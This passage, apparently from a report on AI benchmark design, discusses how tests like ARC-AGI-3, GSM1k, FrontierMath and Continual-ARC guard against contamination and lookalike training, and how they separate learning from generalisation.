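Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) showed how narrow such learning can be in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They wrote level generators for four games that could each produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty setting. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, their best agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five levels that people had designed. In another game, Solarfox, an agent did about as well on the human-designed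 levels as on the generated ones. The number of possible levels is therefore a poor guide to how varied they are. A designer can learn more by adding test levels from a different source.

Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, propose generating worlds with their own laws of nature. They worry that a problem stops being new once a developer has seen an agent fail at it, because the developer can then build in a solution. In their design, what a developer learns about one world may not help in the next, and some of the laws keep changing.

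They would let developers know how the worlds are generated. They argue that an agent that had learned to handle the whole range could also adapt to the real world, because they consider the real world similar to one of the generated ones. This argument is the weak point of the proposal, which they describe as a conceptual design and have not built. Agents in Frogs can master a generator's range and still fail on similar levels made by someone else. It would also be hard to compare such an agent with people if a world's laws were too strange for people to learn.

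### Competitions with hidden games

Organisers can also prevent preparation by keeping the games secret. The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, was one of the first to use a large number of unseen games, according to *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018). Researchers submitted agents without knowing which games the agents would play. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that each set had ten games with five levels each, and that the organisers needed a new set for every event.

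To produce so many games, the organisers used a simple language that describes the objects in a game, what happens when they collide and how the game ends. This kept the work manageable, but it also gave the games a lot in common. In the main contest, agents received the positions of the objects, sorted into types such as characters and portals, and could try out moves in a simulator before making them. ARC-AGI-3 players have to find out for themselves what the objects are and what their moves will do.

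A program called YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests. It contained several agents and a component that selected which one played. Its developers did not know the games, but they could prepare strategies for the kinds of game that the language made likely. Some of YOLOBOT's flexibility may therefore have come from the developers' preparation rather than from anything it learned during play.

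One careless choice of test level can distort a result, as happened in the 2018 learning contest. Agents trained on two levels of each game and then played three hidden ones. In one game, the first hidden level was very similar to a training level, and a sample agent scored 61.5 on it but only −1 and 0.3 on the other two.

Hidden tasks can also be so different from anything in training that failure reveals little. The Animal-AI tests of 2019, based on experiments with animals, dealt with this by using one simulated world for both training and testing. The Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues notes that this shared environment makes it more plausible for agents to generalise. In ARC-AGI-3, core knowledge is what the training and hidden tasks have in common.

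### Borrowing games from people

People have invented a huge number of games. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, argue that these are a good basis for a test because games are small versions of real activities, such as planning, navigating and dealing with others. Using games that people made and enjoy also keeps the test within the range of human experience, whereas most environments in a universal measure like Legg and Hutter's would be games that nobody would want to play.

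To build their benchmark, Ying and colleagues sampled 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam, an online store for computer games. They kept popular, well-rated games and had a language model check which suited the test. For example, a game had to be playable within a few minutes and could not require much specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. This left 100 games. Another language model wrote a new version of each, and a person played it and suggested corrections. The whole process took about 30 minutes per game.

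They then compared seven AI models with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Averaged over the games, the best model scored 8.5% of what a typical person scored. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now several generations old.

The main weakness of this source is that a model may already know the game. Every original had at least 10,000 reviews, and popular games often have guides and discussions online. Writing new code doesn't remove that advantage, because advice about an original would probably work for a faithful copy. People rated how closely the new versions matched the rules and actions of the originals, and the average was 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their games private and let players add new rules, which could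 make a familiar game less predictable.

A resemblance can also mislead a model. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3 and found that the models often mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and scored 0% on it. A designer can't tell from the score alone whether a resemblance gave the model a head start or made it waste moves on the wrong rules, so it helps to read the model's reasoning as well.

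### A limited supply of new tasks

Hand-made tasks avoid some of these problems, but they stop being useful once systems can solve nearly all of them. Eleven developers built ARC-AGI-3, and when it appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, although it scored 62.7% with the standard one. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. With that kind of harness, the benchmark could separate the best systems for only about six months.

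The games still have a lot in common, despite the checks for novelty. ARC Prize acknowledges that they share a narrow format, that every game has a fixed goal, and that the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Adding more games of this kind would not show how a system copes with chance or changing goals, so a designer who wants to test those abilities would need to change the format too.

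Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, think the underlying problem is that researchers lack a good way to compare the tasks they choose. They consider small sets of hand-made games too specific, and almost completely random tasks too abstract to relate to the real world. An aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what that change means for the plane. Thórisson and colleagues want something similar for AI tests, so that a designer could take a known task and build another that differs from it by a known amount. The program-length comparison in ARC-AGI-3 is a crude version of this, since it measures how much two solutions have in common but not whether the difference matters.

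Until a better measure exists, a designer can combine the three sources and report a separate score for each. If a system solves 95% of the generated levels but only 40% of the hand-made ones, and people find both equally easy, the designer has reason to suspect that the system, or its developer, has learned the generator.

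## Keeping test tasks out of training

A task stops being novel once a system or its developer has practised on it or a very similar one. This can happen even if the designer never published the task.

### How tasks leak

The simplest way for test tasks to leak into training data is through publication. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In one of them, the task is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. To keep published problems out of their training data, developers often delete any text that shares long runs of words with a test question, but this filter can miss close copies. A Spanish translation of James's problem has the same answer, 624, but shares hardly any words with the original. Some filters compare texts by meaning instead, and the developer then has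 to decide how similar a text must be to a test question before it is deleted.

Tasks can also leak during the test. The leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send each task to the company, which could store it and train on it later. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data. It also leaves web search off, because a search query could expose part of a private task.

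This rule can leave the public without a test result. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private tasks on the model under those terms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic introduced an option that gives customers the same privacy as keeping no data.

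### Training on lookalike tasks

A developer can also prepare for a secret test without seeing any of it, by training on imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines how this could work for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2:

1. The developer asks a model to generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program verifies the solutions, for example by checking each proposed rule against the puzzle's example pairs.
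4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the improved model starts again at the first step.

Nobody has to write or mark the puzzles by hand, so the loop can produce millions of them.

Suppose the public puzzles use 40 basic rules, such as reflecting a shape or filling a hole, and each puzzle combines two of them. There are 780 possible pairs, so a developer could generate 1,000 puzzles per pair and train a model on all 780,000. If the private puzzles use the same 40 rules, the model will have practised every combination in the test, even though neither it nor its developer has seen a private puzzle. Keeping the private puzzles secret doesn't prevent this, because developers can learn the rules from the public ones. A private puzzle that used a 41st rule would still be new to the model.

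Practice puzzles can help a model solve the private ones without matching them exactly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that models that reason step by step can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know. They regard this as real progress, but it also means that a dense set of practice puzzles can give a model examples close enough to a private task for it to solve that task. A high score then shows some ability to adapt, though to smaller differences than the designers intended.

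### Gemini 3 and the colour code

In December 2025 the foundation said it believed that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way. ARC Prize (2025), published with that year's competition results, gave evidence from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, but the model received them as rows of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses 3 for green and 6 for magenta. A model that matched ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

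This is strong evidence that the model had learned ARC's colour code in training, but it doesn't show how. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with programs and articles about them, so the model could have learned the code from ordinary web text even if nobody generated practice puzzles for it. The quotation doesn't show that Google trained on private tasks, or that knowing the colours helped the model find the rule. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it raised scores.

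Comparing scores across versions of a test also does not establish whether a model practiced on its tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Practice on the older puzzles could explain the lower score on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration, so a model that had not practiced might show the same drop.

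ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks after training on the public ones. This broke no rule, because the designers had provided the public tasks for training. A better experiment would compare two copies of a model, only one of which had trained on ARC material. Without that comparison, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped o3.

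### Dividing the tasks into sets

ARC-AGI-3 divides its games into three sets according to who may see them.

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | To show the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models take the test | To score commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of partners | To score competition entries |

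ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

The fully private set is the safest, but models that run only on their developers' computers can't take it. Competition entries can, because they run offline. Faisal reports that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. So few people have seen these tasks that a leak probably doesn't explain the score. The entry could still have trained on similar tasks, because the private tasks have the same format as the public ones.

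The foundation accepts that the semi-private tasks may slowly leak despite its agreements with companies. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, which is expensive when each version needs new tasks and new human testing. It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can practise on the public tasks, which should raise the public score. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

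### Making the private tasks different

To make lookalikes less useful, ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ in kind from the public ones. The private games have a wider range of rules, few of which appear in the public games, and players have to combine rules in more complicated ways. A developer who generated a million imitations of the public games would still have to guess what else to include.

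One drawback is that outsiders can no longer judge from the public games what the official score measures. Another is that public and private scores become harder to compare, since a gap may come from the games themselves. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the public games being easier by design, and *ARC-AGI-3* also describes them that way. But ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set. While it is unclear which set is harder, a change in the gap is poor evidence of a leak.

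The private games also share their grid and controls with the public ones, so practice on generated games could still help. The foundation can exclude a harness built for one test from its official ranking, but it can't inspect a company's training data. It relies partly on market pressure instead, verifying a commercial model only if its interface earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that much revenue from customers needs its model to work well on other tasks too. This rule keeps smaller developers' commercial models out of the verified ranking, however good they are.

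The foundation also excludes scores on the public games from its official ranking. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying people's moves. The software company Agno also reached 100%, with an agent that reused what it learned in earlier runs, and Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* warns that the private games are harder. Because the ranking excludes public scores, researchers cannot produce an official score on their own, and readers have to trust the foundation's tests.

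### Announcing the kinds of change in advance

If a tester keeps everything about a test secret, outsiders cannot check whether the tester chose the tasks fairly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes that testers announce what kinds of change a system will face and keep the particular cases secret. For example, a tester might register publicly that a system will face delays of up to a week, the loss of some of its tools, and reworded questions. A computer then picks the cases at random, using a starting number called a seed. The tester publishes the seed only after the test, and anyone can then repeat the draw to confirm that it produces the same cases.

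A dishonest tester could still try many seeds in private and use the one that suits a favoured system. Having an outside party draw the seed would prevent this.

A more serious problem is that the announcement tells developers what kind of practice material to generate. Sometimes this does no harm, because a system that has been trained to retain information for a week has gained a useful ability. But a system that practises on reworded questions may learn only the tester's habits of rewording. Advance registration therefore works best for changes that a developer can prepare for only by improving the ability in question. (Altered versions of known tasks raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

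### Checking an old test with fresh questions

If a test has been public for years, a tester can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers. They then checked the match in three ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on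 both sets.

Some models from 2024 scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Scores dropped consistently across the Phi and Mistral families. Models more likely to generate the text of the GSM8k problems also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised part of the test. But even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do more than repeat answers.

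The leading models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been capable enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

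This method can detect memorised questions, but it could easily miss training on similar ones. GSM1k imitates GSM8k so closely that a model trained on a million generated practice problems would do well on both. To detect such training, a tester needs questions that require the same ability in a different format.

A more recent comparison uses Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, but it scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Witness result is consistent with such training but is much weaker evidence than GSM1k. Witness is not a matched copy of ARC-AGI-3,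 so differences between the games could also explain why Opus 5 did not pull ahead.

### Who should hold the answers

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but it did not explain who had access to the problems until 2025, after contributors and other researchers had raised concerns.

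Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many contributors to the benchmark did not know about these arrangements.

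None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. In a reply on the page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it had kept to the agreement. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician as saying that OpenAI had tested o3 itself and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% result.

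Access can help even a developer that never trains on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* notes that a developer that can run a test at any time can use it to guide improvements. Access can also inflate the reported score. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any given problem. If the developer runs them all on 300 problems and reports only the best score, that score will average nearly 30% through luck alone.

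Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised to tell them about funding and data access before they take part in future work. OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising, but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions was an improvement in 2025, when o3 could solve only about a quarter of the problems, but it offers less protection against a stronger model, which can work out the solutions from the statements. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

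It is therefore safer for an independent tester to hold both the questions and the answers, and to give a developer nothing before the test. A developer can still help pay for the test. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but publishes the donors' names and gives them no special access to its private or semi-private tasks. It tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool and does not let sponsors delay the publication of a result.

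## Testing learning first and generalisation second

Keeping a task secret makes it new to the system, but the system can fail it either because it didn't learn the task or because it couldn't generalise what it learned. Suppose two household robots, A and B, each get lessons on 20 unfamiliar coffee machines. A tester then swaps the buttons on every machine, and each robot makes coffee on 6 of the 20. Robot A had learned to use only those 6 before the swap, while Robot B had learned to use all 20. Both score 30%, although A is bad at learning and B is bad at generalising. The tester can tell these weaknesses apart only by checking which machines each robot could use before the swap.

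The original ARC puzzles do not allow a separate check of whether a solver has learned the rule, because each puzzle both teaches and tests what an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* calls a "mini skill". A solver that produces the wrong grid may have inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

### A procedure in stages

In 2016 Bieger and colleagues proposed training a system on one set of tasks, either for a fixed time or until it reached a fixed level of performance, and then testing it on another set. They would compare its results with those of a system trained only on the second set, to see whether the earlier training had helped or hurt.

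One experiment shows why the check on learned tasks matters. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) describes 44 kinds of question about sequences of images. The researchers trained networks on 43 of them, tested the networks on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the 44. Accuracy averaged 85.4% on the omitted tasks, compared with 26.7% for guessing. It averaged 95.7% on the trained tasks, so accuracy was about 10 points lower on new tasks, and most of the remaining errors would probably have occurred even if the networks had trained on those tasks. Both averages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best of ten networks for each task.

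A full version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Measure the system before it learns anything, so that the test does not count old knowledge as new learning.
2. Teach the tasks under a fixed budget of demonstrations, attempts or time.
3. Set a pass mark for the taught tasks, such as 8 correct answers out of 10.
4. Freeze the system, so that it can use what it has learned but cannot add to it.
5. Test it on fresh cases of the taught tasks and apply the pass mark.
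6. Test it on changed versions of those tasks and on tasks it has never seen.

The cases in step 5 have to be new because a system could pass old ones by storing the answers. Without step 4, the system could keep learning during the test, and its score would depend on the order of the questions.

The tester also needs a control, which is the same system with its memory wiped before every case. A capable model can solve many puzzles from scratch, and the control shows how many. Only the difference between the learner's score and the control's is evidence that the lessons helped.

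The pass mark lets the tester report both the share of tasks that the system learned and its success rate on changed versions of those tasks. These are 30% and 100% for robot A, and 100% and 30% for robot B. The success rate can mislead on its own, because a poor learner may have passed only the easiest tasks. It is fairer to compare A and B on changed versions of the machines that both learned to use.

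When a task is completely unseen, the system has had no lessons on it that the tester could check, so the tester has to look at the taught tasks as a whole. If the system learned hardly any of them, its failure on unseen tasks is weak evidence about whether learning carries over.

### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes a test that follows most of these steps. It applies Chollet's suggestion to score a solver by how much feedback it needs. The system sees an ARC grid and a label that identifies the task. It can either submit an answer and find out only whether it is right, or ask for a demonstration. Each wrong answer or demonstration adds 1 penalty point, with a limit of 8 of each. A system that never solves the puzzle gets the full 16 points, however many attempts and demonstrations it used. A system that asks for three demonstrations, gives one wrong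 answer and then succeeds gets 4 points, or 25% of the maximum.

The learning stage is a stream of 200 puzzles, eight from each of 25 tasks. Up to four tasks are active at a time. Each task appears in a short burst, then returns with a new grid after a gap of up to 141 puzzles. A program generates the grids, so the system can reuse a rule it stored earlier but not an answer.

The researchers then freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test has four new grids from each of the 25 tasks. The unseen test has one grid from each of 100 tasks that never appeared in the stream. Nobody tells the system that a test has begun, and nothing it learns from one test puzzle carries over to the next.

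The score for each test is the share of the control's spending that the learner saves:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

Here U is the average percentage of the budget that the learner uses on the test, and U₀ is the percentage that the control uses. Suppose the control uses 50% on both tests, while the learner uses 10% on seen tasks and 40% on unseen ones. The learner's share saved is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8 on the seen test and (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2 on the unseen test. Lenton and colleagues call the first result memorisation and the second generalisation. Memorisation in this sense includes applying a remembered rule to a new grid, not only recalling an answer.

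Another formula measures learning during the stream itself:

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

U* is what the same system would use if it had perfect memory. It would use as much as the control on its first visit to a task and nothing on later visits. If the control uses 48% on every visit, a system with perfect memory would use 48% on one visit in eight and average 6%. Memory can therefore save at most 42 points. A learner that averages 27% has saved 21 of them, so L is 0.5.

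These shares don't show the absolute size of the saving. A learner that cuts its use from 100% of the budget to 90% saves only a tenth, but that is ten times as much of the budget as a learner saves by halving its use from 2% to 1%. The researchers therefore publish the budgets alongside the shares.

### What the systems kept, and what carried over

Lenton and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two models, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. They gave the models several ways to keep what they learned. The simplest system saved every demonstration it had paid for and replayed it for free when the task returned. Another had the model write a program for each task and saved the program if it reproduced the demonstrations. A third used a harness called prime-agent, in which the model could write its own notes. The last method changed Qwen's weights.

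| What the system kept | Model | Saved on seen tasks | Saved on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Qwen | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Demonstrations | GLM | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Programs | Qwen | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Programs | GLM | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Its own notes | Qwen | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Its own notes (three runs) | GLM | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Notes, with instructions to save programs | Qwen | 0.03 | −0.01 |
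| Notes, with instructions to save programs | GLM | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Changes to its weights | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.29 |

GLM with stored programs did best on seen tasks, and a test that used only those tasks would have ranked it as the best learner. But a program for one task does not solve another, and this system's saving on unseen tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the systems that kept demonstrations, programs or notes, only GLM with its own notes made a measurable, though small, saving on unseen tasks.

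The researchers read the stored files and found different causes for the low scores for notes. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle. The harness selected these without information about which task was coming, so the right rule reached GLM on only 40 of 154 returns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, running in the openclaw harness, wrote 84 notes in one run when asked to save anything useful, but it opened the note for the current task on only 1 of 131 returns. Both systems had stored what they needed but failed to retrieve it. A learning stage can also fail at storage, and the score alone does not show which failure occurred.

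To change Qwen's weights, the researchers let it play, asked GLM what it would have done in each position Qwen reached, and trained Qwen to imitate those replies. Qwen then solved about 49 of the 100 unseen tasks, compared with 19 for the control.

Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 unseen tasks inside the harness but 31 without it. When given the page of playing rules that its teacher had read, the untrained model solved between 22 and 33 tasks per run. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it had learned something about the puzzles as well.

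The size of the saving depends on the control. The trained model used about 60% of its budget on unseen tasks and the control used about 85%, which gives the saving of 0.29. The plain model without a harness used about 73%, which would reduce the saving to only about 0.17. A control that performs badly inflates the saving, so a tester should also run the model without its harness.

The experiment shows that training on a teacher's replies can carry over to new tasks where notes from the same teacher did not. When GLM instead wrote notes and programs for Qwen, and both models had instructions on how to use them, Qwen saved 0.34 on seen tasks and nothing on unseen ones. This doesn't mean that weights are always a better place to keep knowledge than notes. Qwen trained on 21,047 of GLM's replies, which contain 162 times as much text as fits in its context. The score also counts only demonstrations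 and wrong answers, and leaves out the teacher's help and the computation, which together cost about $1,250.

Learning from a wider range of tasks also seems to help. With 50 tasks in the learning stage, the saving on unseen tasks rose from 0.29 to 0.40. With 100 tasks it was 0.39, or 0.46 after the researchers retrained the model on all the collected replies at once. But more tasks also meant more puzzles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

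### Limits of the experiment

The models are small, and the main results come from one fixed stream of puzzles. The researchers also tested GLM on other streams, though without weight training. Stored programs again saved more than stored demonstrations, which saved more than unguided notes. The margins of error do not include the variation that could come from training Qwen again from the start.

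The 100 unseen tasks do not appear in the stream, but they are not strictly held out, because they have been public for years and either model may have been trained on them. The control had the same exposure, which makes the comparison fairer. The researchers had also used 23 of the 100 tasks to choose the settings for weight training. Without those 23, the saving is 0.27. The researchers keep a private set of 50 new rules for verifying other people's systems. AI agents wrote these rules, and no person has tried to solve them.

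Strong models pose a different problem, because a model that solves nearly every puzzle at first sight has little left to learn from the stream. As GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the most that memory could have saved it fell from 50.8 points of the budget to 26.5. Lenton and colleagues have therefore built harder streams from ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but have only early results from them.

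### Using one rule in several ways

A system may solve fresh cases of a task and still have learned it narrowly. Someone who knows the rule behind a puzzle can do more than produce the next answer. They can also explain the rule, for example, or spot a wrong answer. *PotARCin* tests five such uses of the rule in an ARC task:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it.
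- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
- **Inversion:** work back from an output grid to an input that could have produced it.

On 400 public tasks from ARC-AGI-1, five models solved 63–89% in the usual format but passed all five extra tests on only 21–58%. Each model's score fell by 25 to 52 points. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer tasks than MiniMax M2.5 in the usual format (63% compared with 73%) but passed all five tests on more tasks (39% compared with 21%). On 50 new tasks written for the study, no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the tasks.

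Much of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than such a calculation predicts, because a model that passes one test on a task is more likely to pass the others.

In a more telling, staged analysis, the researchers selected cases in which a model had written a correct program for the rule, which showed that it could work the rule out. They then looked at its mistakes on classification, generation and inversion. On the public tasks, the model's program agreed with its wrong answer only 21% of the time, so most of the mistakes contradicted a rule that the model had stated correctly.

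This could be a failure to apply knowledge, or the model may have inferred a different rule in some tests. Each test began in a new context, so the model had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. Chance variation was also large. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were passed in both. A stricter version would give the model its own program before the other tests. Any mistakes it still made would be failures to apply knowledge.

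The study also lacks a human baseline for the five uses, so it doesn't show how often people pass all five tests on the same task. For the new tasks, two or three members of the research team tried the usual format, and a task stayed in the set if at least one of them solved it. The models are also several generations old and ran mostly at low reasoning effort.

### Retesting after a delay

To check whether learning lasts, Reynolds proposes teaching a system new facts, procedures and concepts, testing it at once, and testing it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days. Each retest takes place in a new session, without tools or any text from earlier sessions. The retention score is

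$$R = \frac{1}{|T|\,|D|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{\delta \in D} \min\left(1, \frac{s_{t,\delta}}{s_{t,0}}\right)$$

T is the set of taught items and D the set of delays. The score on item t is s₀ straight after teaching and s_δ after delay δ. Suppose a system gets 80% right straight after teaching, then 72%, 60% and 40% on the three retests. It has kept 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 of what it learned, and R is about 0.72.

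The ratio doesn't measure how much the system learned initially. A system that scores 20% after the lesson and 20% a week later gets a perfect 1, so a tester should publish the initial score as well.

Reynolds would leave out items on which "baseline accuracy" is above 95% or below about 10%. The upper limit makes sense for the score before teaching, because it removes items the system already knew. But the lower limit makes sense only for the score straight after teaching, which the formula divides by. A tester who applied it to the score before teaching would throw out the items that were completely new to the system, which are the best evidence of learning.

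Reynolds has not tried the proposal on any system, and the choice of delays suits people better than machines. People forget over a week partly because other things happen to them. Saved files and weights stay the same unless something changes them, so if the system sits idle, the result after seven days should match the result after one hour. The tester should therefore give the system other work during the interval and record how much.

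Continual-ARC measures its gaps by the number of puzzles for this reason. After training on 100 tasks, Qwen saved 0.55 on the half it had seen most recently and 0.47 on the other half. The difference is small enough to be chance. But the training kept revisiting all the earlier puzzles, which is a good way to prevent forgetting, and a system trained only on its latest puzzles might have done worse.

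### How far apart the stages should be

The designer also has to decide how different the final test should be from the lessons. Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind studied this question systematically in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018). They generated puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and the solver chooses the missing picture from eight options.

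Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. If the relation is a steady increase, the object is a shape and the attribute is colour, the shapes get steadily lighter or darker. Because a program builds every puzzle from these parts, the researchers could decide exactly which parts or combinations to leave out of training.

The researchers trained their best network separately for each kind of difference between the training and test puzzles. They then tested it on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, which checks learning, and on puzzles that differed in the chosen way, which checks generalisation. Guessing would get 12.5% of the answers right.

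| How the changed puzzles differ from training | Trained kind | Changed kind | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, apart from being new | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 |
| Shades and sizes fall between those in training | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 |
| Two familiar attributes occur together for the first time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 |
| Two familiar rules occur together for the first time | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 |
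| A new rule combines familiar parts | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 |
| A rule concerns the type of line, which no training rule did | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 |
| A rule concerns the colour of shapes, which no training rule did | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 |
| Shades and sizes lie beyond the range in training | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 |

A designer could not have worked out this order from the rules alone. Puzzles with shades between the familiar ones have the same logical structure as puzzles with shades beyond them, but the network's accuracy dropped 15 points on the first kind and 52 on the second. Barrett and colleagues also note that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colour of shapes, where the network did no better than guessing. How much harder one stage is than another depends partly on who or what is taking the test, so the designer has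 to measure it.

A network can also improve on the trained kind of puzzle without improving on the changed kind. In another version of the experiment, the network had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as solve it. When the changed puzzles used shades and sizes beyond the training range, this raised the network's score on the trained kind from 69.3% to 93.6%, but its score on the changed kind fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. When the changed puzzles instead combined two familiar rules for the first time, the same method raised the score on them from 41.9% to 56.3%. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey of later work, describes a network that was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of puzzle but failed completely on values outside the training range.

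Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing the scores on changed puzzles from one row to the next, because some sets of puzzles may be harder. To check this, one could train another copy of the network on every kind of puzzle and test it on the same changed sets. If that copy also did badly on a set, the low score would reflect the difficulty of the puzzles rather than their distance from the training puzzles.

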